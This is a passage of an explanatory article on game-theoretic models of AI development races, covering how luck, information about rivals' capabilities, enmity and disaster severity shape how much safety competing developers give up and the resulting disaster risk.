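# AI race games under uncertainty: how luck, hidden capabilities and unequal returns to safety spending change equilibrium behaviour and disaster risk

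## How an AI race is written down as a game

An AI race game is a mathematical model of rival developers who each want to build a powerful AI system first and can go faster by taking less care. It belongs to game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The rivals may represent companies or states. Researchers use these games to work out how much safety each rival would give up under given conditions, and how likely a disaster then becomes.

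Much of the literature goes back to a short model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which competing teams can skimp on precautions and the winner's system may be unsafe. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) generalised the model to allow for luck. It is about states and dangerous military technology, with AI as one case among several.

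### The basic game

There are two teams. Each starts with a capability x, which stands for talent, money, computing power and whatever else determines how fast it could go without precautions. Chance assigns each team its capability, independently, somewhere between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value in that range equally likely. Each team then picks a safety effort s between 0 and 1, at the same moment as its rival. Safety effort slows a team down one for one, so its performance in the race is

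k = x − s

The winner deploys its system, and the winner's s is also the probability that no disaster follows. A winner with s = 0.8 runs a 20 percent risk of disaster. The loser's safety effort has no direct effect on this risk, because the loser never deploys anything.

Since s cannot exceed 1, µ determines how much a team can gain by reducing safety, relative to the range of capabilities. With µ = 10, a team that drops every precaution gains a tenth of that range. With µ = 0.5, the weakest possible team can overtake the strongest by dropping every precaution if the strongest keeps full safety.

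A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If the rival wins safely the team gets 1 − η, where η (the Greek letter eta) is the enmity between the two. At η = 0 a team does not mind who wins. At η = 1 it minds a rival's safe victory as much as a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, give the intermediate reading: with an enmity of 0.4, losing to the rival is 40 percent as bad as a disaster. Altogether, team i facing rival j can expect

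u_i = s_i · P(i wins) + (1 − η) · s_j · P(j wins)

### From performance to the chance of winning

The probabilities in that expression need a formula of their own, which economists call a contest success function. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya list tournaments, lobbying for privileges, armed conflict and sport among its uses. Armstrong and colleagues take the bluntest version, in which the team with the higher performance always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the logistic form instead:

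P(i wins) = exp(m·k_i) / (exp(m·k_i) + exp(m·k_j))

Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(m·k_i) turns this into 1 / (1 + exp(−m(k_i − k_j))), so only the gap between the two performances matters. The number m is the decisiveness of the race. If one team leads by 0.2, it wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^−0.2), or about 55 percent, at m = 1, and about 88 percent at m = 10. At m = 0 each team has an even chance whatever it does, and as m grows without limit, the probability that the leading team wins approaches 1. Emery-Xu and colleagues associate low decisiveness with novel technology, where researchers have to search widely for an idea that works, and high decisiveness with the next iteration of an existing technology.

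The other common choice is the share form, which Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, use:

P(i wins) = p_i / Σp

Here p is a team's performance and Σp the total over all teams, so a team with 60 percent of the total performance has a 60 percent chance of winning. The chance depends on the ratios between performances in this share form, and on the gaps between them in the logistic form. If performances of 1.0 and 0.8 grow to 10 and 9.8, the leader's chance drops from 56 percent to just over 50 in the share form but stays the same in the logistic form. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared the two families and noted that, oddly, a side that commits nothing in the share form is certain to lose, however little its opponent commits. In the logistic form it keeps some chance. The logistic form is also more practical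 for the basic game because x − s can be negative, and a negative share can't be a probability. Jensen and colleagues avoid this problem because their teams' performance comes from computing power, which can't be negative.

### Best responses and equilibrium

Suppose teams A and B are equally capable, with m = 10 and η = 0.8, and each can choose only full safety (s = 1) or cutting corners (s = 0.8). The table below shows their expected payoffs, with A's first in each cell.

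| | B keeps full safety | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps full safety** | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.26, 0.73 |
| **A cuts corners** | 0.73, 0.26 | 0.48, 0.48 |

In the bottom left cell, for example, A has given up 0.2 of safety and so leads by 0.2, which gives it a 0.88 probability of winning the race. Its payoff is 0.88 × 0.8 for winning safely plus 0.12 × 0.2 for when B wins, or about 0.73.

A team's best response is the choice that gives it the highest expected payoff, given the other team's choice. A's best response is to cut corners whether B keeps full safety (0.73 versus 0.60) or cuts corners (0.48 versus 0.26). Likewise, B's best response is to cut corners whatever A does. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which each team's choice is a best response to the others', so no team can gain by changing only its own choice. The only Nash equilibrium in the table is the bottom-right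 cell, where both teams cut corners.

Both teams would prefer the top left. In equilibrium each gets 0.48 instead of 0.60, and the risk of disaster rises from zero to 20 percent, yet neither team is more likely to win than before. Still, neither team made a mistake. If A alone cuts corners, its chance of winning rises by 38 percentage points, while both teams bear the resulting disaster risk of about 18 percent (0.88 × 0.2). A's payoff rises by 0.13 and B's falls by 0.34.

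The outcome is worse when teams can choose any level of safety effort. With these same numbers, a team's best response to a fully safe rival is about s = 0.83. The best response to 0.83 is about 0.69, and the best response to 0.69 is about 0.57. The responses keep falling towards 0.25, which is the best response to itself. At that equilibrium, the risk of disaster is 75 percent and each team's expected payoff is 0.15. In the model, teams choose once and at the same time, but Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach an equilibrium this way, each cutting its safety a little in response to the other.

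Game theorists call the pattern in the table a prisoner's dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, applies it to states. Two countries such as the United States and China can end up in a situation where neither gains by slowing down alone, though both would gain by slowing down together.

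Not every race has this shape. The basic game makes that easy to miss because it gives a disaster a payoff of 0, and losing to a bitter rival already pays close to 0. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint about a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), lowers the disaster payoff to −C, where C can be arbitrarily large. Its formulas reduce to the basic game when C = 0. With the table's numbers, full safety becomes a best response to full safety once C passes roughly 0.7, at which point a disaster is not quite as bad as a safe win is good. Mutual corner-cutting also remains an equilibrium until C reaches about 9.

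Between those values there are two equilibria, and the difficulty is whether the players can trust each other. Roussel and colleagues explain stable outcomes in general with another example that has two equilibria. Two friends have different favourite coffee shops, but each would rather be with the other than alone at their favourite. Meeting at either shop is a stable outcome, and the mathematics can't be used to predict which one they will end up in. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma of this sort, assuming that states put survival first.

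The same progression appears in a game built differently. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a company that always develops unsafely risks losing everything it has earned, while its rival is unharmed. If each company must be either always safe or always unsafe, both developing unsafely is the only equilibrium when that risk is below about 52 percent, and both developing safely is the only equilibrium when it is above about 92 percent. Between those values, both outcomes are equilibria. Much of the argument over whether AI development is "really" a prisoner's dilemma therefore seems to depend on how bad the players think a disaster would be, which game theory can't determine.

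### What the teams know about each other

In the table, A and B know they are equally capable. Real teams may not know how their capabilities compare, and researchers distinguish three information states.

In the no-information case, neither team knows its own capability or the other's. Armstrong and colleagues justify this assumption by arguing that AI researchers had a clear idea of their resources but did not know how hard AI was or which route would lead to it, so they could not tell how much capability those resources gave them. Each team picks a single safety level, and because their situations are identical, the analysis looks for an equilibrium in which both pick the same one.

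With public information, every team knows all the teams' capabilities. Each team then chooses its safety effort based on the capability gap Δ, which is the leader's x minus the laggard's.

Private information makes the game harder to analyse, because each team knows its own x but only the range from which its rival's was randomly drawn. Suppose A is choosing between the two options in the table and knows that B keeps full safety, but not whether B is level or 0.4 behind. If B is level, A does better by cutting corners, as before. If B is 0.4 behind, A will almost certainly win even with full safety, which is worth 0.99 to it, compared with 0.80 for cutting corners. Weighing the two cases by their probabilities, A cuts corners only if it puts the chance that B is level above about 59 percent.

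B is also working out its best choice, so a strategy under private information is a rule, s(x), that sets a safety effort for every capability x a team might have. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a pair of these rules in which each team's choice, at every capability it might have, is the best on average against the other team's rule. The term "Bayesian" refers to treating probabilities as degrees of belief.

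In all three states, the figure of interest is the disaster risk, the probability that the race ends in catastrophe, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have and over who wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe it as the risk seen by a neutral third party who does not know the teams' capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that this risk can rise as the teams learn more.

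### Five things a team may be unsure of

A team in a race may be unsure about five things: its own capability, its rival's capability, who will win given both teams' performances, when the race will end, and how effective safety work is. "Uncertainty" in this literature can mean any of these, and they enter the mathematics in different places.

Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish luck from uncertainty about one's own capability. In a race with low decisiveness, a team may know exactly how strong it is and direct its resources accordingly, yet still lose to a weaker rival who happens on the right idea. A team that does not know its own capability has a more basic problem, because it cannot tell whether its resources contribute to progress at all.

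In Roussel and colleagues' model, σ equals 1/m and measures luck in the contest, although they describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. The two winning probabilities in their formulas always add up to 1, so one of the competitors always reaches superintelligence. To represent doubt about whether it is possible, the model would need a third outcome in which nobody wins.

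The basic game leaves out the finishing date, because the teams choose once and the race is over. Other models include timing. In the race described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. After the fifth round and each later one, the race stops with probability 0.2, so it lasts nine rounds on average and neither company knows which round will be the last. Unsafe development gives a higher payoff in every round, and its downside comes only at the end, as a risk of losing everything. Models in continuous time use a hazard rate, the probability per unit of time that something happens given that it has not happened yet. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) extends a line of work on patent races that began in 1979 by adding a hazard of disaster that all the racers share.

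The remaining factor is the returns to safety, meaning how much the probability of avoiding disaster rises with each extra unit of spending or effort. In the basic game a team cannot be wrong about this, because s is both what the team sacrifices for safety and the resulting probability of avoiding disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the effects of safety research are known.

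Jensen and colleagues drop the assumption in one version of their model. There, the odds of avoiding disaster depend on the computing power a team spends on safety, multiplied by a productivity factor. The teams may disagree about how large the factor is. Each knows what the other believes but acts on its own belief. A team that believes the factor is low thinks safety takes a lot of computing power, and Jensen and colleagues call such a team safety-conscious. If a team instead believes the factor is four times its true value and thinks it has spent enough to be 80 percent safe, it puts its odds of avoiding disaster at four to one. The true odds are one to one, so its system has a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster.

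## Races the most capable team always wins

Armstrong and colleagues published their model as a technical report in 2013 and as an article in *AI and Society* in 2016. The model is the basic game with infinite decisiveness, so even the smallest lead in performance decides the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a strong assumption, but it makes the equilibria simple enough to work out by hand.

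The same method gives the equilibrium in each information state. A team must gain nothing by cutting its safety effort by a tiny amount ε. The cut raises its chance of winning, and turning a loss into a win is worth s − (1 − η)s = ηs when both teams have safety effort s. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in each race the team would have won anyway.

### Neither team knows its capability

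Suppose both teams choose the same s. A team that cuts by ε now also beats a rival who is up to ε more capable, and the probability of meeting such a rival is about ε/µ. The expected gain is therefore ε·ηs/µ. The team was going to win half the time, so the expected cost is ε/2. The two balance when

s = min(1, µ/2η)

The cap at 1 applies when µ is at least 2η, because a team at full safety then gains nothing by cutting corners. With µ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, both teams choose s = 0.8.

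### Each team knows only its own capability

Safety effort is now a function s(x) of a team's capability x. Armstrong and colleagues assume that performance, x − s(x), rises with capability, since a team that could improve its chances by being less capable would discard some capability. The more capable team therefore wins, and a team with capability x wins with probability x/µ.

This time a small cut goes further. A stronger rival spends part of its extra capability on safety, so the teams' performances lie closer together than their capabilities do. If safety effort rises at rate s′ as capability rises, a cut of ε overtakes rivals who are up to ε/(1 − s′) more capable. The gain is ε·ηs/(µ(1 − s′)) and the cost is ε·x/µ, so the balance is

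ηs = x(1 − s′)

A straight line through zero solves this, which gives

s(x) = min(1, x/(1 + η))

Weak teams take the most risk. At η = 0.9, a team with x = 0.2 chooses s of about 0.11, so if it won, the chance of disaster would be 89 percent. With µ = 1.44, it wins 14 percent of the time.

The strongest possible team, with x = 1.44, chooses a safety level of about 0.76, which is still less than the 0.8 that every team chooses when no team knows any capabilities, including its own. Learning its own capability never makes a team more careful when η is at most 1, because µ/(1 + η) is then never more than µ/2η.

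### Both teams know both capabilities

The leader wants as much safety as it can afford without being overtaken. If it chooses s, the laggard can win only by going below s − Δ, where Δ is the capability gap. Winning that way is worth just under s − Δ to the laggard, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − η)s. The laggard has no reason to overtake as long as s is at most Δ/η. The efforts are therefore

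leader: min(1, Δ/η)

laggard: (1 − η) · min(1, Δ/η)

When Δ = 0.3 and η = 0.6, the leader chooses a safety effort of 0.5 and the laggard chooses 0.2. If the laggard reduces its effort to just under 0.2, it wins and gets a payoff of about 0.2. If it loses, it gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it is indifferent between winning and losing. If the leader had chosen 0.6, the laggard would have overtaken, because winning with an effort of almost 0.3 would have given it a payoff of almost 0.3, compared with 0.24 for losing.

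The leader's 0.3 advantage in capability cancels the laggard's 0.3 advantage in corner-cutting, so the two tie on performance, and the solution works only if the leader wins ties. Under that rule, other pairs of efforts, such as 0.4 and 0.1, are also equilibria. The reason for preferring 0.5 and 0.2 comes from the version of the game with luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that this version has a single equilibrium at every finite level of decisiveness, and that this equilibrium approaches the formulas above as decisiveness grows.

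When the teams are level, Δ is 0 and both abandon safety altogether. Whoever wins, disaster is certain.

### Average disaster risk

The disaster risk is the average of 1 − s for the winning team. Without information, every team chooses the same s, so the risk is 1 − s. With private information, the winner is the more capable of two random teams, so its capability x has probability density 2x/µ². With public information, the risk depends on the capability gap Δ between the teams, which has density 2(µ − Δ)/µ². Integrating over these densities gives the following risks.

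| Information state | Disaster risk at lower µ | Disaster risk at higher µ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 − µ/2η, for µ below 2η | 0 |
| Private | 1 − 2µ/(3(1 + η)), for µ below 1 + η | (1 + η)²/(3µ²) |
| Public | 1 − µ/(3η), for µ below η | η/µ − η²/(3µ²) |

At an enmity of 0.9, the formulas give these risks:

| µ | None | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
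| 1.44 | 0.20 | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.21 |

Risk falls in every column as µ rises, because cutting corners then helps a team less relative to differences in capability. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that research should favour technical approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage, though they think the technology mostly determines µ.

Ignorance is the safest state throughout. Whether private or public information is riskier depends on µ. With private information, the winner is dangerous only if both teams are weak, and the probability of that falls as 1/µ². With public information, the winner can be dangerous whenever the teams are close in capability, however strong they are. The probability of that falls only as 1/µ, so public information becomes the riskier of the two as µ rises.

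The crossing point follows from setting the two risks equal. For µ between η and 1 + η, public information is riskier when

(1 − η/µ)³ > (1 − η)/(1 + η)

At η = 0.9 this means µ above about 1.439, so the row for 1.44 lies almost on the crossing point. For µ of at least 1 + η, the condition is

µ > ((1 + η)² + η²)/(3η)

Emery-Xu and colleagues print this second inequality with (1 + η)³ in place of (1 + η)² in both their 2023 manuscript and the journal version, but direct integration doesn't produce the cube. With the cube, public information would become the riskier state at η = 0.9 only when µ exceeded 2.84, yet at µ = 2 the risk is already 0.38 with public information and 0.30 without it. The cube looks like an error. It changes the threshold but doesn't affect their explanation of why the order of the risks changes.

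The crossing point also depends on enmity, falling from about 2.17 at η = 0.25 to 1.67 at η = 0.5. Less hostile teams can therefore share information safely over a wider range of conditions, and sharing can also reduce their risk more. At µ = 1, going from private to public information cuts the risk from 47 to 23 percent when η = 0.25, but by only two percentage points when η = 0.9.

Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that teams share more knowledge when µ and enmity are both low, and keep it secret when either is high. They doubt that anyone could control this very well, and note that secrecy can undermine the trust that agreements need.

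### Enmity and the number of teams

Lower enmity reduces the risk, or leaves it at zero, in all three information states. With µ = 1.44, lowering enmity (η) from 0.9 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 20 percent to zero without information, from 49 to 36 percent with private information and from 49 to 31 percent with public information. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims.

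As enmity (η) approaches zero, the risk also approaches zero in the public case, but in the private case it approaches 16 percent at the same µ. A team with almost no capability almost never wins, so it loses almost nothing by cutting safety, and even slight enmity makes that worthwhile. Teams just above it must then also cut safety to stay ahead, and so on up the range of capability. If enmity is exactly zero, there is also an equilibrium in which every team keeps full safety. I would expect slight enmity to add little risk in a race where a tiny lead was not decisive.

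Bova and colleagues add a "windfall clause" to the game, a pledge by the winner to give part of its profits to good causes. The pledge can lower enmity even if the rivals' feelings about each other don't change. Suppose the winner gives away half, and the teams regard the donated money as 40 percent as bad as a disaster, on the same scale that η uses for a rival's victory. Bova and colleagues' formula then multiplies enmity by 0.625, so an enmity of 0.9 becomes 0.56. With µ = 1.44 and public information, the risk drops from 49 to 34 percent.

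More competitors usually raise the risk of disaster. Without information, each of n teams chooses a safety effort of µ/(nη), which falls as n grows because each team wins less often and so has less to lose by cutting corners. With public information, the leader's effort depends on its lead over the second-best team, and that lead averages µ/(n + 1). With µ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 20 to 68 percent without information, and from 49 percent to about 73 or 74 percent in the other two information states.

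With private information, adding teams can reduce the risk when µ is high. Only weak teams take large risks there, and the more teams there are, the less likely it is that the best of them is weak. At η = 0.5, five teams are safer than two once µ passes about 3.8, but by then the risk with two teams is only about 5 percent, so adding teams can't reduce it much. Armstrong and colleagues favour encouraging teams to merge. They note that splitting teams up would help only in special conditions, and that someone would have to make sure the separated teams didn't remember each other's capabilities.

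### Dropping out

One objection to the whole argument is that a team facing near-certain disaster would do better to publicly commit to dropping out than to race. Suppose two teams know they are equally capable. In equilibrium, neither takes any precautions and both get 0. If one withdraws, the other can win with full safety, and the team that withdrew gets 1 − η, where η is the level of enmity. Even at an enmity of 0.9, it gets 0.1, which is more than it would get by racing.

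Both teams can gain from one withdrawing even when one is ahead. In the example with Δ = 0.3 and η = 0.6, the leader gets 0.5 and the laggard 0.2. If the laggard withdraws, the disaster risk falls from 50 percent to zero and both payoffs double, to 1 and 0.4. The laggard gains nothing only at η = 1, where a rival's safe victory is worth no more to it than a disaster.

The game excludes this option for two reasons. Every team has to race, and the teams choose simultaneously, so none can act first and let its rival respond. The second restriction matters more, because if a laggard could visibly commit to full safety, the leader could adopt full safety too, and the result would be the same as if the laggard had left.

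The commitment must be credible. Suppose the leader in the example believes the laggard's promise and chooses full safety. The laggard can then return to the race, win with a safety effort of just under 0.7, and get about 0.7 instead of 0.4. In general, the laggard gains by breaking its promise whenever Δ is less than η. Without a promise, the leader cuts corners in that same range, so a promise alone fails in every case where one is needed. The laggard would have to do something that the leader could check and that would be hard to reverse, such as handing over its computing power. Hidden capabilities would make the checking harder.

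Between equal teams, the one that stays in the race gets 1 and the one that withdraws gets 1 − η, so each would rather wait for the other to withdraw. Game theorists call this a game of chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. If neither team withdraws, they are back in the original race.

The pledge has the same credibility problem, since a winner with transformative AI might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. It takes effect only if every competitor signs, which deals with the reluctance to sign alone. Bova and colleagues, who propose it, also find that signatories rarely want to back out after learning each other's capabilities. But the winner would still be tempted to keep the money. The objection therefore seems to me right about the incentives. It shows that the near-certain disasters in the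 model depend on the absence of binding commitments, but not that real teams could make such commitments.

### What the formulas can establish

A closed-form result is an exact formula, so it covers every value of µ and η. Readers can check it by hand, which reveals the misplaced exponent. It can also refute a general claim, such as that rivals are always safer when they know more about each other. One consistent model in which they are less safe shows that the claim needs further assumptions.

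These results don't estimate how likely an AI disaster is. The formulas calculate a probability from µ and η but include no measurements of either, so the 49 percent above depends on two chosen values. The results also depend on what the model omits. For example, a company that skimps on safety may lose customers and reputation before the race is over, so a model that counts the speed it gains but not the reputation it loses will make skimping look more attractive than it is. Armstrong and colleagues list several refinements, including vague information about capabilities, enmities that differ between teams, and adjustment by teams over time.

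The assumption that the most capable team always wins is probably the one that matters most for the findings on information. With public information, evenly matched teams give up all safety because the slightest extra cut would decide the race. When luck also affects the outcome, that temptation weakens, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information can then be safer than private information, even at high enmity. In their model, the equilibrium under public information no longer has a formula, except in the limit where luck disappears.

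## Races in which luck can decide the winner

The results so far assume that the better performer always wins. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022; an early draft of the model published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in 2023) calls that assumption extreme. Progress in AI can come from more computing power or from better algorithms, and a team choosing between them can't be sure which will work better, so a slightly stronger team can lose.

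In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out that top AI labs regularly published their capabilities results and still invested in safety, although the certain-winner model predicts that rivals who know they are close will give up safety. Luck could explain this behaviour. Low enmity or fear of losing customers could too, so the observation alone doesn't favour luck.

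### What a small sacrifice buys

In the logistic contest, each team adds a random bonus to its performance, and the highest total wins. The bonuses follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, so the difference between two of them follows the logistic distribution, which gives the logistic formula for winning. The standard deviation of that difference is about 1.8/m. At m = 10, luck typically shifts the gap between two teams by about 0.18, as much as a team gains by giving up 0.18 of safety. At m = 1, the typical shift is 1.8, more than a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

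When two evenly matched teams are at full safety and enmity is 0.9, each has an expected payoff of 0.55. One team considers cutting its safety effort to 0.9.

| Decisiveness m | Chance of winning after the cut | Payoff after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 0.52 |
| 5 | 62% | 0.60 |
| 10 | 73% | 0.68 |
| No luck | 100% | 0.90 |

In every row, the safety cut creates a 10 percent risk of disaster if the team wins. At m = 1, the cut raises the team's chance of winning by only 2.5 percentage points, so the team does better to stay safe.

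### Two level teams

The equilibrium for level teams follows from the same balance of gain and cost as before. If a team wins with probability P, a cut of ε raises that probability by ε·mP(1 − P), which is the slope of the logistic curve. Each extra win is worth s_i − (1 − η)s_j, and the cut costs εP in added disaster risk. Dividing both sides by εP gives the first-order condition, the point at which a tiny change in either direction gains nothing:

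m(1 − P) · (s_i − (1 − η)s_j) = 1

Level teams choose the same s and each win half the time, so the condition becomes mηs/2 = 1. With the cap at full safety,

s = min(1, 2/(ηm))

This worked special case assumes that the teams know they are exactly level, and it is not one of the numbered propositions in the 2023 article. At η = 0.9, both teams keep full safety up to an m of about 2.2. Their safety effort then falls to 0.44 at m = 5 and 0.22 at m = 10, raising the disaster risk to 56 and 78 percent. Only the product of enmity and decisiveness matters, so halving either has the same effect.

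Emery-Xu and colleagues write in their summary that even moderate uncertainty keeps close rivals out of a race to the bottom. That depends on what counts as moderate. Luck doesn't have to outweigh everything else, because both teams stay safe at m = 2.2, where a team that dropped every precaution would beat a fully safe, otherwise equal rival nine times in ten. But at m = 5, where the same reckless team would win 99 times in 100, disaster is more likely than not in equilibrium.

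### Teams that don't know their rival's capability

Proposition 1 covers the case in which neither team knows any capability, including its own. Both choose

s = min(1, µ / (2η[F(µ) − F(0)]))

Here F(c) is the probability that a randomly chosen rival's capability, adjusted for luck, is below c. The term in square brackets is the share of rivals whose adjusted capability falls between 0 and µ. Without luck that share is 1, and the formula reduces to the µ/2η of the certain-winner model. Luck moves some rivals outside that range, which lowers the share and raises safety effort. With µ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, safety effort is 0.80 without luck, 0.89 at m = 10 (where the share is 90 percent) and 0.99 at m = 5 (where it is 81 percent). As µ shrinks towards zero, all teams become equally capable and the formula becomes 2/(ηm), as it should.

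Proposition 2 gives the strategy of a team that knows its own capability x but not its rival's:

s(x) = min(1, ∫F(c)^η dc / F(x)^η)

Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that performance rises with capability, which Armstrong and colleagues had assumed. They also show that safety effort rises with capability, so a stronger team uses part of its advantage to improve safety and keeps the rest as a lead.

The first-order condition helps explain why, because it contains the factor 1 − P, a team's chance of losing. This factor is 0.2 for a team with an 80 percent chance of winning and 0.8 for a team with a 20 percent chance. If a win is worth the same to both, a small cut in safety offers the weak team four times as much gain relative to the added risk. The strong team has few losses left to avoid, and it would bear the extra danger in many races it would have won anyway. A team with private information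 must average over its possible rivals, but a higher x still gives it a better chance against them.

Luck raises safety effort most for the weakest teams. With η = 1, µ = 1.44 and m = 5, the formula gives an increase from 0 to 0.24 for the weakest possible team and from 0.72 to 0.82 for the strongest.

This formula seems to have a flaw. As µ shrinks to zero, every team knows that its rival is exactly as capable as itself, so the answer should again be 2/(ηm), but at η = 1 the formula gives about 1.39/m instead of 2/m. The proof in Emery and colleagues adds luck to the rival's capability before the rival picks its safety effort, as if a team could foresee a lucky break and take more precautions because of it. In the game they describe, luck comes after that choice. The formula is still exact in the limit without luck. Where luck matters, it's safer to treat it as an approximation that makes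 nearly equal teams look more reckless than they would be.

In Proposition 4, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that disaster risk always rises with m, unless the risk is zero, both with no information and with private information. Readers can check the no-information result from Proposition 1, because the share in square brackets grows with m. The private-information result appears to depend on the formula in Proposition 2, so it may need checking again.

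### When luck makes things worse

For public information, Proposition 4 is weaker and establishes only that the risk is higher as m grows without limit than as m approaches zero. In simulations, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the risk climbs steeply with m and then falls slightly once m exceeds 20, so in that upper range a little more luck (a lower m) makes the race more dangerous.

The table below shows how this can happen with a single known gap, where the leader is ahead by 0.2. It gives the solution of the two teams' first-order conditions at η = 0.9.

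| Decisiveness m | Leader's safety effort | Laggard's safety effort | Laggard's chance of winning | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 41% | 53% |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 34% | 73% |
| 20 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 23% | 81% |
| 40 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 13% | 82% |
| No luck | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0% | 78% |

Adding a little luck to the certain-winner race (from the bottom row to m = 40) raises the risk by four percentage points. About half of the increase comes from the laggard, which now wins 13 percent of the time with almost no precautions. The other half comes from the leader, which gives up some of its own safety to build a margin because a tie is no longer enough. As luck increases further, both teams become more careful, and by m = 10 this extra care outweighs the laggard's extra wins.

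The harm from luck is clearest when the leader is far ahead. With a gap of 1 and no luck, the leader can choose full safety and still be certain to win, so the risk is zero. At m = 5 the leader still chooses full safety, but the laggard chooses a safety level of 0.34 and wins 16 percent of the time, so the risk is about 10 percent. The risk returns to zero only when m falls below about 1.4, where the laggard also has no reason to cut corners.

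Luck lowers the risk of disaster when the teams are level, because it makes both more careful and it doesn't matter for safety which one wins. When one team is known to be ahead, luck also makes the safer team win less often. A small amount of luck can then raise the risk overall, because this effect can outweigh the benefit of weakening the temptation to cut safety.

Another reason to doubt the reassuring half of the result is that the parameter m affects only who wins. When nobody knows which research will succeed, nobody may know which precautions work either, and Emery and colleagues concede in a footnote that safety research might become less predictable in a noisier race.

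### Believing that the race is decisive

A team chooses its safety effort before it knows how lucky it will be, so its choice depends on what it believes m to be. Emery and colleagues suggest that AI would be a highly decisive race if researchers became convinced that running known algorithms on more computing power was enough, especially if they expected a sudden jump at a certain scale. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can itself be dangerous.

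The published model can't directly represent a team that is wrong about decisiveness, m, because it assumes both teams know the true value. But the first-order condition still works when each team applies its own value. Suppose two level teams with an enmity of 0.9 are in a race where m is 2. If both know this, both keep full safety. If B alone believes m is 10, and each team knows what the other believes, B's safety effort drops to 0.76. A still has the correct m, but B's lower safety effort reduces A's chance of winning, so A has more to gain from a small cut and reduces its own effort to 0.93. The disaster risk rises from zero to 17 percent.

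If both teams believe that m is 10, each chooses 0.22 and the risk is 78 percent, even though the technology has not changed. If only one team is mistaken, the risk rises much less, because B has less reason to cut safety deeply while A remains careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues propose a related extension in which decisiveness is private information, and a state cuts corners on safety because it believes its rival thinks the race is decisive.

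### Luck and the case for a pause

Roussel and colleagues use the same contest to ask when a state would gain by pausing work on superintelligence. Their σ is 1/m, so a larger σ means more luck. Each of two states either pauses, with s = 1, or races, with s = 0.85. They base the 15 percent risk on surveys of AI researchers, though they note that median forecasts for human extinction are often nearer 5 percent. The payoffs are

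u_i = P(i wins) · [s_i − (1 − s_i)C] + P(j wins) · [(1 − W)s_j − (1 − s_j)C]

W, the winner's advantage, has the same role as enmity, and C measures how bad a catastrophe is. At W = 1, losing to the rival has a payoff of 0, so at C = 1 a catastrophe is worse than losing by the same amount that a safe win is better.

Racing against a state that pauses adds 0.15 to a state's effective lead. The value of that lead depends on luck, through B = (1 − s)/σ. Let P be a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice. If its rival pauses, the state does best to pause as well when

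C ≥ (W/(1 − s)) · (1 − e^−B) · (1 − P) − 1

It does best to pause even against a rival that races when

C ≥ (sW/(1 − s)) · (e^B − 1) · (1 − P) − 1

With W = 1, these conditions produce the following outcomes.

| Gap Δ | Luck σ | Both race | In between | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9: both race or both pause | C above 8.9 |
| 0 | 0.2 | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2: both race or both pause | C above 2.2 |
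| 0.2 | 0.1 | C below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6: only the laggard races | C above 3.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | C below 0.7 | 0.7 to 1.6: only the laggard races | C above 1.6 |

More luck lowers every threshold because it makes a head start of 0.15 worth less, which is also why luck protects level teams in the basic game. A smaller prize for winning also lowers the thresholds. For level states at σ = 0.1, reducing W to 0.7 lowers them from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9.

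Roussel and colleagues call the four kinds of outcome "worlds". In Preemption both states race, in Safe Harmony both pause, and in Trust either can happen. In Subversion, the leader pauses because it's likely to win anyway and has little to gain from extra risk, while the laggard races in the hope of winning. With a gap of 0.2, σ = 0.1 and C = 2, the laggard wins 38 percent of such races. The risk of catastrophe, which comes entirely from the laggard, is therefore about 6 percent, compared with 15 percent when both states race.

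How far does this support a real moratorium? One difficulty is the choice between exactly two options. If level states could pick any safety effort, the earlier derivation would give

s = min(1, 2(1 + C)/(ηm))

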